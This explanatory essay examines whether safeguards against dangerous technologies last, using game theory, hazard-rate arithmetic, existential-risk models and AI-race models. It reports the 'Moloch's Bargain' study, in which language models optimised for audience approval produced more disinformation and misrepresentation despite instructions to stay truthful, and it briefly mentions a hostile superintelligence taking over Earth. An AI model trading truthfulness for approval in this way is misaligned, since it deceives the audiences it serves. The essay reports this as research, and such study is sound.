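# Can humanity's gains against dangerous technologies last?

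## What counts as a lasting gain against a dangerous technology?

A dangerous technology is one whose use, misuse or accidental failure could kill or injure people on a large scale. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are the usual examples, and many researchers now add the most capable AI systems. Governments, companies and scientists have tried to reduce such dangers by banning some technologies, slowing others and making many of the rest safer to use. Some of these measures have lasted for generations, while others failed within a few years though the danger remained. Game theorists, historians of weapons, scholars of regulation and philosophers have studied why, mostly separately and in different terms, so this section begins with a few definitions.

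### Gain and lapse

A gain is anything that lowers the danger from a technology. Examples include a treaty, an unwritten norm among scientists, an engineering method that makes a reactor less likely to melt down, and a company's voluntary pause. A lapse is the loss of a gain while the danger it guarded against remains.

Dropping a safeguard counts as a lapse only if the danger remains, judged by the evidence available at the time. NASA quarantined the first astronauts to return from the Moon in case they had brought back lunar microbes, and ended the practice after tests found none. This was not a lapse, because nobody lost any protection. It would have been a lapse if NASA had ended the quarantine to save money before testing the samples, even if nobody then fell ill.

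The line is harder to draw in practice for two reasons. First, a danger can look small because the safeguard is working. A disease that vaccination has made rare may still be harmful, and a country that stops vaccinating because the disease is rare has let a gain lapse. The relevant danger is the one people would face without the safeguard. Second, those who bear the burden of a rule have a reason to call the danger small, so the parties seldom agree at the time whether relaxing the rule is sound or a lapse. A rough test is to ask what changed. Relaxing the rule may be sound if someone learned something new about the hazard, but it probably isn't if restraint only became more burdensome.

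Gains also come in degrees. Scholars of international relations judge a norm's strength by its legal character, how far states comply with it and how widely they accept it. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) notes that these measures have often led to competing conclusions. For safety, compliance matters most. A ban that every state endorses but several ignore still has some value, though it protects people less than full compliance would.

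### Four ways a gain ends

The most visible way a gain ends is defection, in which a party breaks a shared restraint for its own advantage. The rule may still formally exist afterward. *Why norms rarely die* lists several international norms that scholars have pronounced dead or dying, including those against torture and unrestricted submarine warfare. It argues that norms mostly survive, even though compliance rises and falls, states make exceptions, and "saboteurs" try to roll them back. That may well be right about norms, but a gain can still be lost if the norm survives without providing the protection it once did.

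A gain can also end when a legislature repeals the rule or a state withdraws from the treaty, or less visibly, when officials reinterpret the rule or cut its funding until it has little effect. In *Norm challenges and norm death*, Panke and Petersohn (2016) used six case studies to examine why some challenges abolish a norm and others only limit it. They found that challengers work through non-compliance where no international negotiation system surrounds the norm. So defection and repeal can be two stages of one process, with open breach taking the place of the formal vote that would be held elsewhere.

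Technical change can make a rule ineffective even if nobody breaks or amends it. For example, a law that controls a list of named chemicals doesn't cover a new compound with the same effect. Political scientists call this general pattern policy drift. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, by Galvin and Hacker, defines it as a change in a policy's outcomes that comes from failing to update its rules as circumstances change. Drift can happen without anyone deciding on it, and opponents who want to weaken a rule need only block updates to it.

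The last way a gain can be lost is that people forget why the safeguard exists. Those who remember the accident retire, and the safeguard keeps costing money while the accidents it prevents go unseen. Someone then removes it in good faith. Forgetting also makes the other ways of losing a gain more likely, because few people will defend a rule against a lobbyist or a rival state when nobody can explain its purpose.

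### The prisoner's dilemma

Defection is the easiest of these endings to model, and the standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two accomplices sit in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both are worse off if both confess than if both stay silent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working for the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in early 1950. Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prisoners to explain the idea to psychologists.

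Two rival states can take the place of the prisoners, and developing a new weapon can take the place of confessing. Each cell lists State A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to B. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Both sides racing is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. The result is the same for any payoffs where racing alone beats shared restraint, shared restraint beats a shared race, and a shared race beats holding back alone.

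The argument requires few assumptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each player needs to know only its own payoffs. Neither state has to be malicious or misread the other, and a state certain of its rival's restraint would still do better by racing. But the argument does assume a single round of play, and the situation is quite different when the same parties meet repeatedly and can punish each other later. It also assumes that the payoffs stand in this order, which is an empirical claim about each technology. If a state would rather share restraint than race alone, perhaps because the weapon is expensive and has little military use, then mutual restraint is stable too.

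### Multipolar traps

With more than two parties, the same structure becomes a multipolar trap, in which competition pushes everyone to give up something they all value. The best-known account is the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which takes the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses it for the process by which competitors sacrifice one value after another to stay in the contest. In one of its examples, rats have filled an island. A sect that gives up art to spend more time foraging outbreeds the rest, and after some generations no rat makes art. Military spending works similarly. A country that spends too little risks invasion by a neighbour that spends more, so nearly all countries pay for weapons they would prefer nobody had. The competitors end up in about the same relative positions as before, but without the value they sacrificed.

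A promise is not enough to end a competition that leaves everyone worse off. The Alignment Forum's *Moloch* gives the example of scientists who spend more and more hours on grant applications to keep up with one another, though together they win no more money. If they all agreed to cap the hours, each would still have a reason to break the agreement.

Alexander names four restraints that keep these traps from making life uniformly terrible. Spare resources let people do things that don't help them compete. Physical limits make some sacrifices counterproductive, as when a slave owner who starves his slaves gets less work out of them. Competition sometimes rewards what people value. A coffee grower, for example, has to please its buyers and keep its workers, at least until it finds a pesticide that raises yields but sickens customers who don't know about it. Finally, people can coordinate by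 making and enforcing agreements. Alexander expects technology to weaken the first three restraints, which would leave coordination as the main one. But governments and other coordinating bodies consist of people who compete for office and status, so they can fall into traps of their own.

The pressure on gains that the essay describes is stronger where competition is harsher. The rats are trapped because a rat that abstains leaves no descendants. But a firm with comfortable margins or a state with secure borders can pay for safety and survive. Escape also doesn't always require everyone to agree at once. Scientists who give more credit to careful colleagues change the incentives gradually.

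There is some experimental evidence that selecting for success can erode a value nobody meant to give up. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for simulated audiences, then trained each model on the versions the audience preferred. When Qwen was also trained to predict the audience's comments, its social media posts beat the untrained model's in about 57.5% of contests, but the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Across the study, harmful behaviour increased in nine out of ten comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5% under the same training. In one sales condition, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more than half for almost no gain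 in sales. Most of the absolute rates were low, however, and the experiment did not include honest competitors going out of business. It therefore supports the first half of Alexander's mechanism, that optimising for success erodes other values, but does not test the second half, that those who refuse die out.

### Hazard rates

The hazard rate describes how exposed a gain is, whatever might end it. It is the chance per unit of time that the gain fails, given that it has not failed yet. If a safeguard has the same hazard rate *h* every year, its chance of lasting *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*.

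| Yearly chance of failing | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

A safeguard with a 2% chance of failing each year has only a 36% chance of lasting 50 years. Several small risks can easily add up to that rate. If defection, repeal, technical bypass and forgetting each carry a separate risk of 0.5% a year, the total is about 2%. Eliminating one of the four raises the chance of lasting 50 years only to 47%, so a treaty with excellent inspections but no procedure for updating its lists would still be more likely than not to fail within 50 years.

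When each danger needs its own safeguard, more dangers make it less likely that every safeguard will last. Suppose ten independent safeguards each guard against a different danger, and each has a 1% chance of failing per year. Any one of them has a 61% chance of lasting 50 years, but the chance that all ten do is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%. If all ten instead guard against the same danger and any one is enough, the chance that at least one lasts 50 years is above 99.9%. Both calculations assume that the safeguards fail independently. A single war or change of government can end many agreements at once, and ten layers that fail together protect no better than one.

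In practice, hazard rates also change over time. A treaty may be weakest in its first years, before it has an inspectorate, or it may weaken later as memories fade. A lasting gain needs a hazard rate that is very low or keeps falling.

### When lapses are repaired

The assumption so far, that a failed safeguard is never restored, is too pessimistic, because legislatures re-enact rules and states negotiate new treaties. Suppose a safeguard lasts 30 years on average and takes 3 years to restore. Over the long run, people are protected about 91% of the time, which leaves about nine unprotected years per century. If the safeguard works perfectly while it is in place, and each unprotected year carries a 1% chance of disaster, the risk over a century is about 9%. If the safeguard were never restored after its first failure, the risk would be close to 49%.

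The share of time without protection depends on the ratio of a safeguard's restoration time to its lifetime. Halving the time it takes to restore a safeguard reduces that share exactly as much as doubling the time it lasts, and may be much easier. *Why norms rarely die* is useful here because a norm that states flout but have not renounced, though it gives no protection today, may be quicker to restore, since nobody has to argue the case from the beginning.

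The 9% figure is probably too low for many real dangers. The model treats unprotected years as ordinary years, but parties tend to abandon restraint in a crisis or a war, when disaster is most likely. It also assumes that lapsed protection can be restored, but a weapon is harder to ban once several states have built it.

### Harms that cannot be repaired

Restoring a safeguard does not repair the harm done while it was missing. After a serious industrial accident, society compensates the survivors and often adopts a stricter rule. A 9% risk of such an accident per century is a recurring harm that can be weighed against the cost of better protection, and people learn something from each accident that helps them with the next. Human extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to learn from it.

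Extending the lapse-and-repair model from a hundred years to a thousand raises the chance of at least one disaster to about 60%. Over ten thousand years, a disaster is nearly certain. If people can recover from the harm, this amounts to an accident about every eleven centuries, but if the harm is irreversible, a safeguard that is in place 91% of the time only delays it.

The philosopher Toby Ord's account of long-term safety centres on irreversible harms. *The precipice* (2020) describes existential catastrophes as "those from which we could never come back", which include unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia as well as extinction. He thinks humanity should aim for existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". *Existential security*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism site EA Forum, defines it more strictly as "a stable state of negligible existential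 risk". Ord considers zero risk impossible, but he thinks a constant low risk is not enough. At a steady 1% per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has already existed. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be better than 90%.

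## How much is a safety gain worth if it is only temporary?

Delaying an irreversible catastrophe is worth something even if the catastrophe eventually comes, because people live their lives in the meantime. Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski built a simple model of the delay's value. The philosopher David Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) uses the model to argue that people who think humanity is in great danger have less reason to reduce that danger than they suppose, unless it will soon pass. A later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, develops the argument.

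### The value of one safe century

The model assumes that every century carries the same risk of human extinction, *r*, and that each century people survive has the same value, *v*. Let *V* be the value of the whole future. People survive the present century with probability 1 − *r*. If they do, they gain *v* and face a future just like the one before, which is again worth *V*. So *V* = (1 − *r*)(*v* + *V*), which gives *V* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4*v*.

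If the risk is removed for this century only, people are certain to get *v* + *V*, which is exactly *v* more than before, whether the risk was 20% or 0.2%. When the risk is higher, there is more danger to remove but less future to save, since the survivors will probably die out within a few centuries anyway, and these two effects cancel out. Likewise, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of *v* at any level of risk.

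| Extinction risk | Value of the future | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in every century | 4*v* | – |
| None this century, then 20% | 5*v* | *v* |
| 10% in every century | 9*v* | 5*v* |
| 1% in every century | 99*v* | 95*v* |

Permanently cutting the risk from 20% to 1% per century is worth 95 times as much as a perfect safeguard that lapses after a century. But a small reduction isn't worth much even if it is permanent. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every century, from 20% to 18%, would add only about 0.56*v*, which is less than one century of perfect safety would add.

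The same reasoning applies to a safeguard that might lapse at any time. If it removes all the risk while it is in place, it is worth *v* times the number of centuries it lasts on average. A treaty with a 2% chance of failing each year lasts 50 years on average, so it adds only half of *v* even if it removes all the risk until it fails.

Half of *v* is still a lot, because *v* is the value of a century of life for everyone on Earth. Thorstad accepts that some measures may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today. He argues against the stronger claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than, say, fighting poverty. In this model, an action that lowers this century's risk by one trillionth is worth a trillionth of *v*, and lifting several people out of poverty may well be worth more.

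The model's most obvious weakness is that it values all centuries equally, when later ones might be worth more, for example because more people will be alive. Thorstad also tries letting a century's value grow with the square of time. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5*v* if the risk is 20% per century, but 49,950*v* if it is 0.2%. So this growth makes reducing risk more valuable, but mostly for people who already think the risk is low.

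### Why total risk must be finite

If the risk is the same each century, the chance of surviving *n* centuries shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if the risks of all future centuries add up to a finite number.

Suppose the risk is 20% this century and halves every century after that. The risks add up to 40%, and the chance of surviving all of them is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, or about 65%. But the risk has to fall fast enough. If it is instead 20% divided by the number of the century, it falls to 10% in the second century, 6.7% in the third and 5% in the fourth, and the sum of the risks grows without limit. The chance of survival is then about 34% after a hundred centuries and 14% after ten thousand, and it continues to fall towards zero.

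In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) state the condition in continuous time. If *X* is the hazard rate added up over the whole future, the chance of never suffering a man-made existential catastrophe is *e*^(−*X*), which is above zero only if *X* is finite.

A temporary gain lowers the risk in a limited number of centuries, so it can't make an infinite sum of risks finite. If the risk was going to fall fast enough anyway, a temporary gain can matter a lot. In the halving example, removing only the first century's risk raises the chance of surviving indefinitely from 65% to 81%. If the risk was going to stay at 20% per century, the same gain leaves that chance at zero, although humanity still gets one century without the risk.

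### The time of perils

Thorstad takes the phrase "time of perils" from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many planets inventing technologies that could destroy them. Some learn to limit those technologies in time, and others die out. To model this, Thorstad assumes that risk stays at 20% per century for a while and then drops permanently to a low level. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

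| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* |

Without a safe period to follow, the same cut is worth 0.1*v. So reducing risk now can be extremely valuable, but only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. *High risk, low reward* gives the example of someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend and should spend heavily on surviving it. Someone with the same daily chance for a whole year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

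If the hypothesis is true, a safeguard only has to last until the danger passes. But Thorstad thinks there is little evidence for the hypothesis. People who believe risk is high usually blame powerful new technologies, and future technologies will probably be even more powerful. Their reasoning therefore seems to imply that risk will rise, so they need some other reason to expect it to fall soon.

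### Wisdom and space settlement

Sagan thought the problem was that humanity's power had grown faster than its wisdom. Ord hopes that humanity will mature, becoming more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad replies in *High risk, low reward* that neither explains why this should happen soon or how it would cut risk by the enormous factor required. By making each government responsible for everyone, unity would give a government with 5% of the world's population twenty times as many people to protect, and would give the governments of India and China, which each have over 15%, less than seven times as many. Thorstad concludes that unity would make reducing existential risk at most about twenty times as important to a large country, which is far too little. He also doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are.

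The calculation about unity seems to leave out its main benefit, that united rivals would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma. Unity might therefore reduce risk by much more than a factor of twenty, though a world government would bring its own dangers. Thorstad is still right that nobody has shown such unity to be likely soon. He also sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by giving a single entity the power to manage all the other risks. This omission is significant because many people who think risk is high also expect AI to transform the world.

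Another hope is that people will settle other planets, so that no single disaster can kill everyone. This would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural existential risk over the next century at about one in ten thousand, and total existential risk at one in six. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would survive a hostile superintelligent machine that had taken over Earth, or an engineered pandemic that its makers could carry between planets. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning before a disaster reached them, but such settlements are probably thousands of years away. If existential risk is 20% per century, humanity has only an 11% chance of surviving one thousand years.

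### Would richer societies buy enough safety?

The most developed case for a time of perils comes from economics. Some economists think that pollution rises as countries industrialise and falls once they are rich enough to clean up, a pattern they call the environmental Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner's *Existential risk and growth* (2020) proposed that existential risk might follow the same curve. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a similar "pivot to safety" in earlier work by the economist Charles Jones, and calls these models consistent with the data.

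Thorstad raises several objections to Aschenbrenner's 2020 model. In the model, consumption causes the risk, whereas most people who worry about existential risk blame technology. Safety research can itself be dangerous. For example, technology for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also direct them towards it. The model also assumes that society spends the right amount on safety, although each country would rather leave the expense to others.

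Trammell and Aschenbrenner answered the objection about consumption with a new model in which technology causes the risk directly. The level of technology, *A*, grows at a steady rate and sets the most that people could consume. A planner chooses the fraction *x* of this maximum that people consume, and gives up the rest for safety by banning dangerous processes or paying for protection such as early detection of pandemics. The hazard rate is proportional to *A*^α × *x*^β, where α measures how strongly technology raises the risk and β how strongly sacrifice lowers it. The model requires β to be larger than α, so a society that held its consumption constant and put all further growth into safety would become safer.

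While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them and they have less to lose in a catastrophe, so the planner gives up nothing for safety and risk rises with technology. Once people are rich enough, the planner begins to give up consumption for safety and the risk falls. Whether it falls fast enough depends on γ, a standard measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing if γ is 1, and less than the previous doubling if γ is above 1.

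- If γ is above 1, the hazard rate eventually falls exponentially, total risk is finite, and humanity may survive indefinitely.
- If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to one divided by time. As in the example of 20%, 10%, 6.7% and 5%, this is too slow, and catastrophe is certain in the end.
- If γ is below 1, the hazard rate levels off above zero, and catastrophe is again certain.

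The planner keeps buying safety until the welfare lost by giving up another 1% of consumption equals the value of the added protection. When γ is above 1, that loss shrinks towards zero as people get richer, while the value of the future levels off, so removing even very small risks remains worthwhile. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a γ of 1.5, in line with macroeconomic estimates. In their simulation, the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today, rises by 2% a year until around 2050, and in the long run falls by 0.4% a year. Humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. The simulation is an illustration rather than a forecast, because they chose some of the numbers to make the curve easy to see.

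The model produces long-term safety even though its planner has no special concern for the distant future and discounts it at 2% a year. But there is only one planner, who always chooses the best policy, so the model leaves out the ways in which gains are usually lost. On the simulated path, safety policy gets stricter forever, and the fraction of possible consumption that people actually enjoy shrinks by about 1.2% a year in the long run. In an online discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that fear of falling behind a rival can drive spending on war and dangerous technology however rich people become. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could overturn their results. Thorstad's point about dangerous safety research also gives a reason to doubt that β is larger than α.

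In the model, slowing all technology to gain time can increase the risk of catastrophe. If the risk comes from technologies that already exist, slower growth means more years spent at each dangerous stage, and stopping growth makes catastrophe certain in the end. If the risk comes from developing new technologies, stopping is safest, but the effect of slowing down is unclear. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a newer version of the paper, concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. This argument is about overall growth and does not rule out slowing one especially dangerous technology while others advance.

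### Extinction risk and impatience

A society that can afford to reduce the risk of extinction might still be too impatient to do so. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that the threat of extinction itself makes people more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. In their model, people in each period face a chance *m* of dying individually and a chance *M* that humanity goes extinct. Purely selfish people multiply the value of next period's consumption by (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*), so both risks make them impatient in the same way. If the population is constant, people who care about their descendants as much as themselves multiply it only by 1 − *M*, because their descendants can still consume what they leave behind when they die, but nobody can if humanity goes extinct.

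If people come to believe that extinction risk is 1% a year rather than 0.1%, the weight they give to a benefit 50 years away falls from 95% to 61%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a society on a dangerous path may find it harder and harder to leave it.

The model doesn't support a conclusion this strong. It derives how much people discount the future, but it doesn't include a decision about whether to pay for prevention. A higher risk makes the future worth less, but it also means a preventive measure can remove more risk. In the Ord-Adamczewski model, these two effects cancel out for any proportional cut in this century's risk. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception for people who believe a measure will work, because those people would also lower their estimate of the risk. That exception probably covers most measures anyone would seriously consider funding.

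The effect also looks small compared with ordinary impatience, which the model leaves out. Growiec and Prettner cite an average discount rate of about 33% a year in experiments and about 5% in macroeconomic models. An extinction risk of 0.1% a year adds little to either. The argument is more persuasive when people believe the risk is several percent a year, and when an investment is slow and its results are doubtful, as with an institution that will take decades to show its value.

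### When safety measures raise the stakes

A temporary gain could also be worse than none. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber, certain to fall, who asks for chalk when she is four feet above the ground. The chalk will help her climb higher, so she may die from the fall instead of breaking a few bones. They argue that AI safety measures may work the same way. Their argument assumes that a serious failure will happen sooner or later, that more powerful systems will do more damage when they fail, and that safety measures postpone the first failure until the systems are more powerful. They add that people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse, from which it follows that people shouldn't adopt the safety measures.

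Saying that failure is certain is the same as saying that total risk is infinite. Cappelen and colleagues defend this claim by pointing out that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires great precision while destruction requires none. They also expect danger to get ahead of safety sometimes, even if the two stay evenly matched on average. These are good reasons to doubt that the risk will ever reach zero, but a certain failure can still be very far off. At a constant risk of 0.1% per century, extinction is about a thousand centuries away on average, and in the Ord-Adamczewski model that future is worth 999*v*.

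The assumption that later failures are worse also holds only up to a point. Cappelen and colleagues note that once a climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, climbing higher doesn't make the fall any worse, though they think AI might do things worse than killing everyone. If a technology could already cause extinction, postponing the failure adds years of life and makes the disaster little or no worse.

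The value of a temporary safeguard also depends on what happens while it is in place. A method that makes AI systems reliable enough to sell may well attract money and speed up development, whereas a moratorium on building more powerful systems limits how powerful they become while it lasts. So the argument applies best to safety measures that allow a technology to advance, and much less to those that hold it back.

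Judging a measure by the size of the first failure has a further problem. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but it is obviously right if nobody can prevent the other two. They answer that the case is less clear if losing the village would have led the town to protect itself. This seems correct, and it means that preventing small accidents has a hidden downside when those accidents would have led people to adopt stronger rules.

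### Buying time

The main reply to all these arguments is that people can use the time they gain to build something that lasts. The Ord-Adamczewski model leaves this out because it assumes that a safe century has no effect on later ones.

Suppose that, if people survive this century, they have a 10% chance of having found a way to cut the risk per century permanently from 20% to 1%. The future is then worth 11.6*v* instead of 4*v*. Removing this century's risk adds 2.9*v*, bringing the total to 14.5*v*, because people are more likely to be alive to use whatever they find. If the safe century also gives them time to work on the problem and doubles their chance of solving it to 20%, the future is worth 24*v*. The temporary safeguard then adds 12.4*v*, more than twelve times what it added in the original model. But if a safe century makes people complacent and their chance of finding a lasting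 solution falls below about 7%, they would have been better off without the safeguard.

The value of a temporary gain depends heavily on how fast people can turn time into protection. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this for an AI company, using judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe if nobody slows it down. A regulator wants to keep the risk near or below 1% a month without delaying any stage by more than 12 months, because a rival might catch up. Safety research would have to cut the danger of the final system by a factor of about 57, which would take at least 17 months at the estimated rate of progress, even with all of the company's computing power.

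If safety research is less than 57% as productive as estimated, no policy can meet both of the regulator's goals. In another plan Gan examines, the company first works only on safety, then develops AI at the original pace and puts its spare computing power into more safety research. At the lowest productivity for which this plan meets both goals, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, so a regulator would have to set the rules without knowing whether a year is enough.

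A pause also leaves some danger, because the systems already in use can still cause harm. In the scenario, the company's computing power quadruples every year, even during a pause. If the company learned nothing during a year's pause and then divided its work as before, it would have four times as much computing power for advancing AI as when it stopped, and would move through the same dangerous stages faster.

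## Why do rivals who would all prefer restraint return to racing?

The prisoner's dilemma ends in a race if the players meet only once. States and companies usually face the same rivals for years, so a party that cheats has to expect its rivals to respond. In a repeated game, even selfish players may keep an agreement if they care enough about the future and notice cheating soon enough.

### How slow detection undermines restraint

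As in the earlier table, each side gets *R* = 3 per round if both hold back, *P* = 1 if both race, and *T* = 5 if it races alone. Players value a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now. This discount factor is between 0 and 1, and it is lower if players are impatient or doubt that there will be a next round. Suppose that both sides hold back until one catches the other racing, and then both race forever. Suppose also that it takes *k* rounds to catch a cheat.

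An honest player gets *R* in every round, which is worth *R*/(1 − δ) in total. A cheat gets *T* for *k* rounds and *P* from then on, which is worth [*T*(1 − δ^*k*) + *P*δ^*k*]/(1 − δ). So cheating doesn't pay as long as

δ^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If δ reflects only the chance of another round, the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, as *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* explains.

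| Rounds before detection | Lowest δ that sustains restraint | Average length of the game at that δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 rounds |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.4 rounds |
| 3 | 0.79 | 4.8 rounds |
| 5 | 0.87 | 7.7 rounds |
| 10 | 0.93 | 14.9 rounds |

Two rivals with a discount factor of 0.75 would keep the agreement if detection took two rounds but break it if detection took three, even though both would still prefer shared restraint to a shared race. A bigger prize also makes the agreement harder to keep. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 5, the rivals would need a discount factor of at least 0.75 even with detection after one round, and 0.91 with detection after three. Restraint also fails if the rivals know which round is the last. Nobody can punish cheating in that round, so both will race in it whatever happens before. The threat of punishment therefore cannot deter cheating in the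 second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Patience and quick detection make restraint possible, but they don't guarantee it. If each side expects the other to race, racing is the best response, however patient they are. Punishing a violation by racing forever is also risky, because a single false alarm ends the agreement for good. Milder punishments make the agreement more likely to survive mistakes, but they deter violations less.

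### A race towards a shared disaster

Rivals may also hold back because a disaster would ruin them all. In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote these remarks and ask why such firms might still fail to stop.

In their model, two firms advance a technology at the same speed until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing the frontier, a disaster could strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep profiting from what they have built.

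If a firm's rival has already stopped, continuing for another moment raises all the firm's future profits by some percentage but risks losing them. The firm should continue until the hazard rate, which is the risk of that loss per unit of time, reaches the percentage growth rate of those profits.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the technology always ends up between two limits. It advances at least as far as a monopolist would take it, because a firm with a rival has at least as much reason to continue. It advances no further than the point where a firm tied with its rival would stop even if it expected the rival to stop at that moment. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and have no reason to continue.

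The upper limit can still be very dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows steadily. If the firms split the market evenly whatever they do, they stop when the hazard rate reaches 0.3, by which time the chance that a disaster has happened is 22%. If the firm that is ahead gets a larger share, they may continue until the hazard rate reaches 0.8, by which time that chance is 78%. Both firms are rational and fully informed, but neither counts the damage its progress does to the other's profits.

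### Slow detection and doubts about a rival

Now suppose that when one firm stops, its rival learns of it only after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground and the danger continues. If the average delay is too long, one equilibrium is for both firms to race until disaster, although they may also manage to stop. If it is short enough, they always stop eventually. But each would like the other to stop first, so they may go somewhat past the upper limit. The shorter the delay, the less they can overshoot.

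Fudenberg and Koh then add doubts about the rival's rationality. Each firm might be a "crazy" type that never stops, and trust is the odds that a firm is rational. There are three zones:

- With low trust, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- With medium trust, two rational firms can stop at the same moment, but they can also race forever. Neither will stop first.
- With high trust, stopping first can pay, and this limits the chance that two rational firms race forever.

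Faster detection can move firms from the medium zone to the low one before it moves them to the high one. In the paper's main example, a race lasts one unit of time on average before disaster. In multiples of current profit, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping beside a "crazy" rival, one that never stops, is worth 0.74. Stopping beside a crazy rival is therefore worth 0.44 less than racing forever. Stopping is worthwhile only if its benefit against a rational rival, multiplied by the odds that the rival is rational, exceeds 0.44.

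Suppose the odds that the rival is rational are 0.09, or about an 8% chance, and the firms plan to stop together. Either could instead continue until it has proof that the other stopped, but if the rival does stop, waiting prolongs the danger. If proof takes 3 units of time on average, waiting lowers a firm's payoff by 5.4 when the rival stops, or 0.48 after multiplying by the odds, so stopping as planned is better. If proof takes 1 unit, the loss is only 3.1, or 0.28 after multiplying, so each firm waits for the other and neither stops. If proof takes half a unit, a rational rival would follow so quickly that stopping first is worth it.

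| Average delay | Stopping together: benefit × odds | Stopping first: benefit × odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 0.48 | 0.13 | Can stop together, or race forever |
| 1 unit | 0.28 | 0.32 | Always race forever |
| 0.5 units | 0.17 | 0.46 | Stopping first can pay |

More transparency does not always help, because faster detection can make stopping impossible. With these numbers, however, that happens only if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at roughly 7–12%. Above that range, faster detection never makes stopping impossible, and below about 5% no amount of transparency is enough. Reaching the high-trust zone may not help much. With a half-unit delay and odds of 0.09, the model guarantees only that two rational firms race forever at most 90% of the time. If each firm saw a 50% chance that its rival was rational, that upper limit would be below 1%.

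The firms need so little trust because the race in this example is extremely dangerous. If the hazard rate were 0.6 instead of 1, the lowest odds at which transparency could guarantee any restraint would triple to 0.15. Rivals who consider a technology only moderately dangerous need more trust to stop racing.

*Racing to Ruin* presents a theoretical model whose results depend heavily on two assumptions. One is that the danger comes only from advancing the technology. If existing systems remain dangerous after everyone stops, stopping is worthwhile only if it keeps the risk from growing, however severe it already is. Firms that already face a high risk may even race for longer, because they have less future profit to protect.

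The other assumption, that stopping is permanent, supports the argument for the upper limit. It also means the model can explain why firms never stop but not why they start again.

### Rivals who can start again

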